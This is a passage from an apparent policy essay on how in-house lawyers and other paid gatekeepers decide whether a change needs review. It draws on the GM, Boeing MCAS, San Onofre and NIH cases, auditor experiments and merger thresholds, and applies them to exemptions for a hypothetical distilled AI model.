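The limit made sense as a financial control because it sent the most expensive claims to the most senior lawyer. But the size of a settlement depends on factors such as the victim's age, injuries and earnings, which don't indicate whether the same part will kill somebody else. Ten settlements of $400,000 over one switch should worry a general counsel more than a single settlement of $6 million over a freak accident, yet under GM's rule only the $6 million settlement would have gone to Millikin. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that other top officials, including Barra, had also known few details.

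After the recall, Millikin required his lawyers to bring him any case involving a death or serious injury before they settled it or went to trial. Fifteen people left the company and GM disciplined five more. In 2015 it paid $900 million to resolve a federal criminal case. GM had counted 13 deaths when it published the inquiry's findings, but a compensation fund it financed later accepted 124 death claims.

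The Center for Auto Safety objected that the inquiry had itself adopted a convenient classification. It argued that by treating the fault as an airbag defect, the investigators had counted only people whose airbags failed as victims, and left out crashes caused by the stall itself. It also complained that they had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch. The group campaigns against car manufacturers and its criticism is predictably harsh, but the investigators' instructions explain part of what the inquiry left out. In testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), their leader said that GM had asked him to determine why the recall took so long, which is a narrower question than how the switch got into the cars.

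### Boeing's MCAS and the meaning of "new"

The 737 MAX contained software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on two flights. In October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. In March 2019, it activated four times in the six minutes that Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was in the air. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

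Boeing had strong reasons to describe the 737 MAX, and everything in it, as familiar. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the certificate of an older model. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly it after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

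According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They preferred to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. The argument over whether Heron Lite is a new model or an update is much the same, except that Boeing's staff wrote down why they preferred one answer.

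Boeing also had to rate how dangerous a malfunction would be. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may have a catastrophic result, so the highest rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing reached the lower rating by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds.

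JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this reliance on pilots who were unfamiliar with MCAS among the faulty assumptions the committee identified. Under this nearly circular reasoning, MCAS was safe enough because pilots would deal with a malfunction, and pilots didn't need to be told about MCAS because it would hardly ever affect them. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew saved the same aircraft from the same fault, but only after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them which switches to use.

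### The expansion that did not reach the training officials

Boeing originally designed MCAS for a high-speed manoeuvre that airline passengers would almost never experience. In 2016 its engineers extended the software to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off, and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far each time it activated. These changes made any description based on the original version misleading.

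The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots needed. Its main contact at Boeing was Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the MAX. In March 2016 he asked the group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight. That November he encountered the low-speed version in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

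The word "unknowingly" matters because until then Forkner may have been passing on an outdated description in good faith. According to the Justice Department, he didn't correct it afterwards, and the group's final report on training omitted MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the expansion, so the agency had the information it needed, but in a different office from the one making the decision.

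In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to defer prosecution. The following year a jury acquitted one of the pilots, Forkner, of fraud. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. Boeing's admission and the verdict are hard to reconcile as judgements of Forkner, but neither side disputed that the training officials had worked from an outdated description of the software.

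Boeing employees also carried out much of the certification on the FAA's behalf. Congress allows this delegation because the FAA can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The committee called the problem "conflicted representation", since Boeing engineers who represented the FAA still had Boeing managers and were paid by Boeing.

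AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification processes, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. But the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old type of aircraft, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the FAA missed the flaws in MCAS in 2015 and 2016, when the software was still changing.

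Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and gives the FAA more control over who represents it. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA required simulator training after all. The inspector general made 14 further recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. Even so, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated unit. (Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors in Delaware over what had failed to reach the board.)

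### How a nuclear plant screens its own changes

GM and Boeing had no single written test for deciding which problems deserved the most scrutiny, but American nuclear plants have had one since 1962. The regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, defines when a plant may change its equipment or procedures without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Each nuclear plant has a safety analysis report that describes its design and the accidents it can withstand. The operator needs a licence amendment for any change that would alter the licence's technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. Four of these concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. Three others cover a new type of accident, a malfunction with a different result, and a breach of the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material. The eighth covers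 a departure from the report's calculation methods. If an amendment is needed, NRC staff examine the change before it is made and the public can request a hearing.

Under the rule, the operator first screens the change to see whether it needs an evaluation. If it does, the operator assesses it against the eight criteria in writing. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, or some 49,000 decisions nationwide. Roughly one screening in a hundred leads to an evaluation. The rule is a filter like the triggers in AI companies' frameworks, but its wording is much more detailed.

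But the operator is the first to apply that wording, and the screening step, which settles most changes, leaves the weakest record. The regulation requires a written basis for each evaluation but not for a change that the operator has screened out, although industry guidance recommends keeping one. NRC inspectors look at a sample every three years, usually after the operator has made the changes.

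### New steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison ran two reactors at San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Each had two steam generators, heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tubes also keep radioactive water from escaping, so a worn tube is a safety problem. The generators were deteriorating, and in 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would replace all four under 10 CFR 50.59. It expected the project to cost about $680 million.

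The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each was 23.6 tons heavier and contained 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. Edison's screening of the first pair sent only three matters forward for evaluation, all about methods of calculation, such as the use of a different computer program to analyse stress. Edison therefore marked the first seven criteria, which apply to physical changes, as not applicable, and answered "no" to the eighth. It concluded that the replacement didn't need an amendment, though it obtained approval for some related changes to the technical specifications.

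An NRC team looked at this paperwork in 2009 as one of 35 items in a routine inspection and found nothing wrong. The inspector who reviewed it spent two or three days on it, and it was roughly his second inspection of this kind. He later told the inspector general that he might have probed further if he had had more experience.

On January 31, 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a tube leaked in one of the newer pair of steam generators. Operators shut the reactor down properly, and the estimated dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. But inspectors found that more than a hundred tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. Edison never restarted either reactor and announced in June 2013 that it would close both permanently.

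The cause was a design error. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) explains that conditions inside the generators were more severe than the designers had calculated, and the flow made the tubes vibrate and hit one another. Edison hadn't considered this problem in its evaluation because nobody had recognised it.

### Would an amendment review have caught it?

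Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC in 2012, arguing that Edison had needed an amendment. Officials gave strikingly different answers.

| NRC official or decision | Did Edison need an amendment? | Could the process have caught the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Regional administrator until March 2013 | Thought major reactor components deserved one | An amendment review would have prompted good questions |
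| Deputy regional administrator until March 2013 | Yes, in hindsight | The NRC would not have approved the design |
| Director of reactor regulation until June 2014 | Gave no direct answer | Self-screening would not have prevented the leak, and that isn't its purpose |
| Acting director in 2014 | Could not tell, because of gaps in the record | Gave no view |
| Formal decision of October 2015 | No | The evaluation had no bearing on the design error |

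The regional administrator made the most specific argument. Edison's design allowed steam to make up as much as 95 percent of the flow's volume at some points, while no other plant exceeded 90 percent. He thought a reviewer would have noticed the outlier and asked about it. This is plausible, because amendment reviewers work from a standard plan and compare plants.

However, he conceded that an amendment review wouldn't have validated the design. The reviewers would have seen calculations containing the same unrecognised error, and they might have accepted Edison's explanation of the unusual figure. The officials were also speaking after the generators had failed. Still, an amendment review would have provided another chance to find the flaw, with more time and more experienced people than the 2009 inspection had.

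The officials' positions in the NRC may have influenced their views. The regional office had done the inspection that missed the weaknesses, and its former head thought inspections were the wrong tool. The former director, whose headquarters office handled amendments, suggested the regional team might have done a bad job. A deputy executive director was blunter about both Edison and the NRC: "They screwed it up and we didn't pick it up."

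The inspector general's staff had a stronger case about the paperwork than about the design. They found at least 14 changes to methods of calculation that appeared in Edison's safety report but not in its screening. The NRC replied that there might have been good reasons to leave some of these out, but that it no longer had enough information to tell. Because operators were not required to record what they screened out, even a nuclear regulator with full powers could not determine, two years after the leak, whether the ruling had been correct.

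The regulation allows an operator to switch to another method without an amendment if the NRC has approved that method for the "intended" application. A follow-up inspection team accepted Edison's change of computer program because the NRC had approved the new program for "similar" applications at other plants. The inspector general pointed out the difference in wording. The NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* maintained that Edison had shown approval for the intended application, and recorded only a minor violation for failing to explain this at the time.

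That decision rejected the petition. An order to seek an amendment would have been pointless with both reactors closed, but the NRC also held that Edison's original ruling was consistent with the regulation. William Dean, who signed the decision, had signed the agency's review of its own lessons seven months earlier, so he was not an outside judge of whether the NRC had allowed something it should have stopped. However, NRC investigators had examined an allegation that Edison deliberately withheld information and did not substantiate it.

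Experience at other plants favours the rule. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators without an amendment for the work and only six with one, and the former director said that none of the 53 had caused the NRC a problem. This record makes it hard to argue that operators routinely used the rule to hide dangerous designs, though it can't prove that each ruling was right.

The NRC left the regulation unchanged. It planned to clarify a misleading sentence in the industry's guidance, train its inspectors better and flag major modifications that might need expert inspection before a plant started using them. These were among 17 actions announced after the review. The NRC's *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015) reported that staff were already working on many of the 17.

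### Which virus experiments reached the federal panel

Some virologists make viruses more infectious or more harmful to learn how a pandemic might start. The US government stopped funding certain such experiments in October 2014. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review by a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The panel would consider proposals that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is a microbe that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that could spread widely and kill many people.

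A proposal reached the panel only if the funding agency referred it. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, programme staff read the proposals first and could pass them to an internal committee, which could recommend sending them on to the department. NIAID told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to involve the committee. The staff knew the science, but their institute existed to fund it, and they had to predict the results of the proposed experiments.

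The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) examines three grants, totaling about $8 million, to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied animal viruses. NIH referred none of them to HHS. The largest, awarded in 2014, supported work on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In May 2016 NIAID staff told EcoHealth that the work under that grant might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that its hybrid viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if one grew much better than expected. NIAID accepted this and ruled that the pause didn't apply. In 2018 it looked again under the new rules and reached the same conclusion, but it added a term to the grant requiring EcoHealth to notify it immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten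 times as well as the natural strain. The research might then need a departmental review.

This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain prediction, because a measurement could reopen the ruling. The approach failed because the measurement didn't reach the people who needed it. EcoHealth's report for the fifth year was due by the end of September 2019. NIH was supposed to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but it didn't ask for the report until July 2021. After receiving it on August 3, NIH staff concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had passed the tenfold limit.

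EcoHealth disputed this, saying that it had started to submit the report in July 2019 and had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report. The auditors found no evidence that it had finished the upload in 2019, and they agreed with NIH that a line in an annual report isn't immediate notification. But they found that NIH had never clearly defined how, or how fast, to give "immediate" notification. NIH told the auditors that it didn't believe the experiments were connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

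For the second grant, staff noticed a possible problem on April 30, 2020, questioned EcoHealth the next day and decided by May 7 that the case did not need to go even to the internal committee, but they added another requirement to stop and report. For the third grant, NIAID told the auditors that it had considered the proposal and found that the rules did not cover it, but gave them no further documents showing that it had considered a referral.

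The auditors did not judge whether any of these rulings was scientifically wrong, saying this was beyond their expertise. They recommended that NIH assess whether staff were following the instruction to err on the side of inclusion. NIH agreed or generally agreed with all their recommendations and described the steps it had taken or planned.

Critics have pointed out how few cases the panel reviewed, and a letter from the office of Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, cited reports of only three grants in its entire existence. Very few scientists may have proposed such experiments, or staff may have been too slow to refer them. Outsiders can't tell which from the count alone, because they would have to read the proposals that staff did not refer. Fera (2023), in *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*, notes that Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, separately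 reported deficiencies in the department's oversight of this research.

In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy under which the scientists proposing the work would make the first ruling on whether it needed review. A committee at their institution would check that ruling, and the funding agency would then make its own assessment. The policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it with a stricter one and paused federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in the meantime.

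## Theory and experiments on gatekeepers who are paid by those they check

Enron's lawyers, the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA and the staff who screened San Onofre's new steam generators were all paid by a company that stood to gain from less scrutiny. These cases can't show how much the pay mattered, because nobody knows what the same people would have decided if someone else had paid them. Legal scholars have worked on this question since the 1980s. Economists and psychologists have since tested parts of the theory, in one case by changing who paid the auditors at several hundred Indian factories.

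### What a gatekeeper needs in order to work

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people for misconduct they could have prevented but neither committed nor profited from. An accountant who refuses to certify false accounts can stop a fraud if the company can't sell its shares without the certificate. Threatening the accountant with punishment may then work better than threatening the managers.

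Kraakman thought this strategy was likely to succeed under four conditions. First, the misconduct is serious, and the penalties the law can practically impose on the wrongdoers don't deter it. Second, gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to prevent it. Third, gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or what alternatives they can find. Fourth, legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

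An AI company's lawyer falls furthest short on the requirement about alternatives. If the lawyer says that Heron Lite needs a review, the product manager may be able to ask a different lawyer, and an executive may be able to launch without asking any. Detection at a reasonable cost is also difficult because lawyers can't test a model themselves. Kraakman was writing about misconduct, whereas a wrong exemption may be an honest mistake.

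### Why reputation was supposed to be enough

If gatekeepers already have strong reasons to be honest, the law adds little. Ronald Gilson and Kraakman argued in 1984 that investment banks have such a reason. Investors can't easily check a company that is selling shares for the first time, but they know the bank, which will return to them with other companies' shares. The bank in effect lends its reputation to each client, and it would lose far more by misleading investors than it earns from any one client.

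Suppose a law firm earns $2 million a year from each of 100 clients, and one threatens to leave unless the firm signs a misleading opinion. If the truth came out, a quarter of the other clients would leave, costing the firm about $50 million a year. The firm does better to refuse as long as the chance of exposure is above 4 percent. An in-house lawyer has only one client, so refusing risks the lawyer's whole income and protects no other fees. The lawyer's professional reputation still matters for the next job, but future employers will rarely hear about a ruling that a model was just an update.

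*Intermediaries Revisited* points out that certifiers who stay in business for decades still fail, although by this reasoning they should be almost infallible. It notes repeated allegations of laxity, self-dealing and collusion against even the most established certifiers, and cites the credit rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, tried to explain why reputation had failed as a check on gatekeepers by the time of Enron. He told Multinational Monitor (2002) that some managers would always overstate their companies' income, so the question was why gatekeepers hadn't detected it. In *Understanding Enron*, he argues that going along with managers' misbehaviour became less risky and more profitable for gatekeepers during the 1990s. Court decisions and a 1995 federal law had made it harder for investors to sue auditors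 and lawyers, and accounting firms were earning growing consulting fees from the companies they audited. Firing an auditor alarms investors, but a company can quietly punish a strict one by buying less consulting from it.

Coffee's evidence is that more companies had to correct their published accounts as these incentives changed. The timing fits his argument, but share prices were also booming and companies were paying managers heavily in stock options, which gave managers more reason to cheat even if the gatekeepers were no weaker than before. Coffee called Enron "maddeningly idiosyncratic" and didn't think one such case could prove a general failure.

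Gilson (1990) asked whether lawyers will want to be gatekeepers and whether their clients will let them. Clients once depended heavily on outside firms that knew their affairs better than they did. As companies hired skilled lawyers of their own, they could more easily judge and replace outside firms, so a firm that refused to cooperate had less power over its client. On this account, in-house counsel make outside lawyers weaker gatekeepers without necessarily becoming strong ones themselves.

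### What tougher liability would cost

One remedy is to make gatekeepers pay more for their mistakes. But they will then charge all their clients, honest or not, for the extra risk. They may also become too cautious. For example, a lawyer who faces ruin for a wrong exemption and gains nothing from a correct one will send even bug fixes to review.

Heavy liability could also drive out good gatekeepers, because careful professionals with valuable reputations have the most to lose from a lawsuit. The work would then be left to people with less to protect. This would be a serious problem in AI, where qualified people are scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations.

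### A model of the choice to skip a review

Simple arithmetic shows why a sensible person might skip a review that is worth its cost. Let *L* be the loss if a model causes a disaster, *p* the probability of a disaster that the review would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. The review is worth having when *pL* is greater than *c*.

Suppose reviewing Heron Lite costs $4 million and a disaster would cost $1 billion. The review is worth having if *p* is above 0.4 percent. If *p* is 1 percent, the review prevents an expected loss of $10 million, which is $6 million more than it costs.

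The person making the ruling weighs different amounts. If the delay costs that person *d* and they would bear a share *s* of the loss, they will skip the review whenever *psL* is less than *d*. Suppose a product executive would lose a $200,000 bonus if the launch slipped, and would bear 1 percent of the loss from a disaster through falling stock and a damaged career. With *p* at 1 percent, the executive's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $100,000, which is less than the bonus, so the executive skips the review.

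The executive would order a review only if *p* were above *d*/*sL*, which is 2 percent here, whereas the right cut-off is *c*/*L*, or 0.4 percent. In general, a person will skip too many reviews if their share of the cost of delay (*d*/*c*) is larger than their share of the loss (*s*). The executive bears 5 percent of the cost and 1 percent of the loss, so the executive's cut-off is five times too high.

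The other figures in this table are equally invented, but they show how the answer depends on who decides.

| Who decides | What a review costs them | Share of a $1 billion loss | Lowest risk at which they want a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected, acting together | $4 million | 100% | 0.4% |
| The company | $4 million | 10% | 4% |
| The product executive | $200,000 | 1% | 2% |
| An in-house lawyer | $50,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
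| The head of safety | $10,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The lawyer loses only a quarter as much as the executive from a delay but is slightly less willing to order a review, because the lawyer would also bear much less of the loss. Moving the decision from an executive to a lawyer doesn't necessarily make it safer. The head of safety would order reviews that cost more than the losses they prevent. The company's own cut-off is the worst in the table, so an employee who weighed only the company's interests would skip even more reviews than the selfish executive.

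If wrong exemptions come to light with probability *r* and carry a penalty *F*, the person skips the review when *psL* + *rF* is less than *d*. The executive would need to expect to lose another $100,000 before wanting a review, so if one wrong exemption in ten comes to light, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million, and the executive would have to pay it personally. For the company, the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 adds only $100,000 to an expected loss of $1 million, against a review that costs $4 million. KPMG's partner made a similar calculation for tax shelters. Doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the penalty and may be easier, since most exemptions now leave hardly any record.

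The model leaves out conscience. Most people would hate to be responsible for a disaster even if they lost nothing by it, which has the same effect as a larger *s*. The model also assumes that people know *p* and estimate it honestly. Someone who wants the launch to go ahead may come to believe that *p* is 0.1 percent, and then even a decider who bore all the costs and losses would skip the review.

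### Asking until somebody agrees

Opinion shopping can succeed even when every lawyer is honest. Suppose Heron Lite does need a review, but the rule is loosely worded and each lawyer has a 20 percent chance of concluding that it doesn't. If the lawyers reach their answers independently, the chance that at least one of *n* lawyers says "not required" is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is each lawyer's chance of saying so. For three lawyers that is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, and for ten it is about 89 percent.

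Shopping for a favourable opinion also makes it weaker evidence. Suppose lawyers answer "not required" 90 percent of the time when no review is due and 20 percent of the time when one is, and that the two situations are equally common. If the company asks a single lawyer who says "not required", there is an 82 percent chance that the answer is correct. If the company was prepared to ask three lawyers and mention only one who agreed, the chance falls to 67 percent.

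In practice the lawyers' answers won't be independent, because they read the same sentence, have similar training, and hear about the model from the same product team. If they all think alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance that at least one of three gives the convenient answer falls from 49 percent to 34 percent. But the company can improve its odds by starting with the lawyer most likely to agree and by learning from each refusal how to phrase the question better. If the chance of agreement rises from 20 percent with the first lawyer to 30 with the second and 40 with the third, the overall chance is 66 percent.

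Lawyers who think alike make it harder for a company to shop for a favorable opinion, but they are also less useful to a company that sincerely wants a second opinion. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies a formula from survey sampling to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the errors of *n* auditors have a correlation of *ρ*, the group is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, three auditors are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. The formula also applies to people, so three signatures from one legal department may be little better than one.

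It is hard to test whether real companies shop successfully for opinions, because nobody sees the opinion a company would have received from an adviser it didn't use. Companies that change auditors often get bad reports from the new auditor too, but this is weaker evidence that shopping fails than it once seemed, because a company in trouble might have been even more likely to get a bad report from its old auditor. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimated how likely British companies were to get an unfavourable report if they switched auditors and if they stayed. The estimates showed that companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choice, so some were shopping by keeping a lenient auditor. This conclusion depends on how well the statistical model predicts the reports companies would have received.

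Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used the same method on Spanish companies and also found that companies shopped successfully for opinions between audit firms. They found no successful shopping between partners in the same firm, although an earlier Chinese study had. The difference matters for in-house counsel because a legal department is more like a single firm than a market. If it behaves like the Spanish audit firms, an executive would gain little by trying another lawyer in the department and would have to go outside the company. The choice of lawyer could decide the answer if the department behaves like the Chinese firms instead.

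Companies may also shop for opinions among other advisers. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* covers large British companies from 2002 to 2008. Chief executives received bigger salary rises in years when their company replaced its main pay consultant. Companies that merely added consultants did not give bigger rises, though the formula implies they would. Perhaps a replacement consultant understands what the client wants. Or the directors may have decided to pay more first and then hired someone to design the package.

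### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must have an annual environmental audit. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and sends a report to the state regulator. The regulator agreed to let researchers change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

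At these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been closest to the engineers' earned more.

Audits under the old arrangement were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and other particles from their boilers, but back-checks at the same plants found that 59 percent did. Of the auditors' readings for these particles, 73 percent fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of their readings falsely showed a plant to be compliant. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than a proper one cost, so some auditors had probably not taken the measurements at all. Gujarat's rules already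 barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that weren't choosing or paying them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, the only ones the regulator usually punished severely.

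Because the researchers changed everything at once, they can't tell how much each part contributed. Auditors reported markedly higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also doubt some parts would work alone. Higher fees without back-checks, for example, would just give a dishonest auditor more money.

The reform made auditors independent and their reports far more honest, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether plants filed a report at all. In the first year 70 percent of plants under the new arrangement filed one, compared with 74 percent under the old. In the second year the figures were 70 and 64 percent. Plants that didn't file usually claimed that they weren't eligible for an audit, even though wrongly failing to file put them at risk of closure and of losing their water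 and electricity. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty plants under the old arrangement were avoiding audits.

Random assignment and central payment don't work for in-house lawyers, because a lawyer whom an outside body assigns and pays is no longer in-house. Back-checks are easier to adapt, since a company could have someone else review a random sample of its exemptions again. But disagreements between lawyers are harder to resolve than differences between chimney measurements, which a second engineer can repeat a week later and compare as numbers. If a second lawyer disagrees about whether Heron Lite is "substantially modified", it isn't obvious which lawyer is wrong.

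### Bias in people with nothing to gain

The auditors in Gujarat presumably knew they were making numbers up, but a lawyer who reads a threshold narrowly may sincerely believe that reading is correct. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

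*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea in three experiments. In one, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor.

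That is a modest difference, but no money changed hands, and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, Enron's disgraced auditor, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Having some of them work out their own answer before seeing the company's had no detectable effect, so asking a company's lawyers to write down their own view before they hear the product team's probably wouldn't help much.

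The other two experiments come closer to the position of a salaried lawyer. In the second, 112 people, recruited largely around two universities, played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After giving their advice, the agents privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came close to the value given by a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents who were paid a fixed fee were biased too, even though they gained nothing from a biased estimate and could lose the bonus.

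The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. The bias appeared again in the third experiment, in which every agent received a fixed fee. More than half of these agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were right.

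A fixed salary therefore doesn't make in-house counsel neutral. Like the agents, they spend much of their time arguing for one side, and a trigger ruling requires them to stop and judge impartially. The experiments are weaker evidence that pay doesn't matter. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between agents on a fixed fee and agents whose pay depended on the sale, but each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The bonus was also only $3. A lawyer who could lose their licence might try harder to be impartial, although effort doesn't help much against a bias they can't see.

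A similar experiment on trigger rulings would be cheap to run. Researchers could give several hundred lawyers the same framework and the same description of Heron Lite, tell half that they worked for the developer and the other half that they worked for a regulator, and count how many in each group called for a review.

### Mergers that no longer had to be reported

Since 1976, American companies planning a large merger have had to notify the competition authorities and wait while officials decide whether to investigate. In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for notification from $10 million in assets to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's summary of research by the economist Thomas Wollmann. The change exempted more mergers from notification without altering which mergers were legal.

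This makes it an unusually clean test of a trigger's effect. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared mergers newly exempt from reporting with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and the number of those mergers that were between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

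The usual argument for the exemption, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), is that small mergers rarely harm competition, so reviewing them wastes time and money. Wollmann's first study didn't refute this. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objected that he had counted mergers without showing that they did any damage, and that some may have made the companies more efficient. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* answered the objection for one industry, kidney dialysis, where small local mergers can leave patients with little choice. It found that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, increased concentration and made care worse, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths.

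The rise in mergers matters as much as the fall in investigations, because companies had apparently been dropping or never proposing mergers that they expected the authorities to question under the old threshold. Much of a review's benefit can therefore come from deterrence, which a count of the models stopped by an AI company's reviewers would miss. If product teams learn that distilled models are exempt, they may start building more of them.

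A deal between Nvidia and Groq, a maker of specialised AI chips, has raised the same issue. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees without acquiring the company, and apparently did not notify the authorities. According to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026), two senators suggested in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia that it might have chosen this structure to avoid a review. Under the merger rules, the authorities must disregard any arrangement that companies adopt for the purpose of avoiding notification. The senators' claim is an allegation, and a company may have good commercial reasons to buy a licence instead of a business.

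Wollmann's results are more informative about how an in-house lawyer tells colleagues where a threshold is, so that they can plan around it, than about how the lawyer interprets a vague rule. They provide little evidence about interpretation because the size of a merger leaves less room for it than a phrase like "substantially modified".

### Gatekeeper theory applied to AI

Recent work on AI mostly concerns outside evaluators, who face a version of the same problem. Brundage and colleagues report that a developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, and that evaluators need its goodwill to get access to the next model. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the company can therefore lose access by displeasing it. An in-house lawyer with a secure job faces a similar risk, because colleagues can stop inviting the lawyer to launch meetings.

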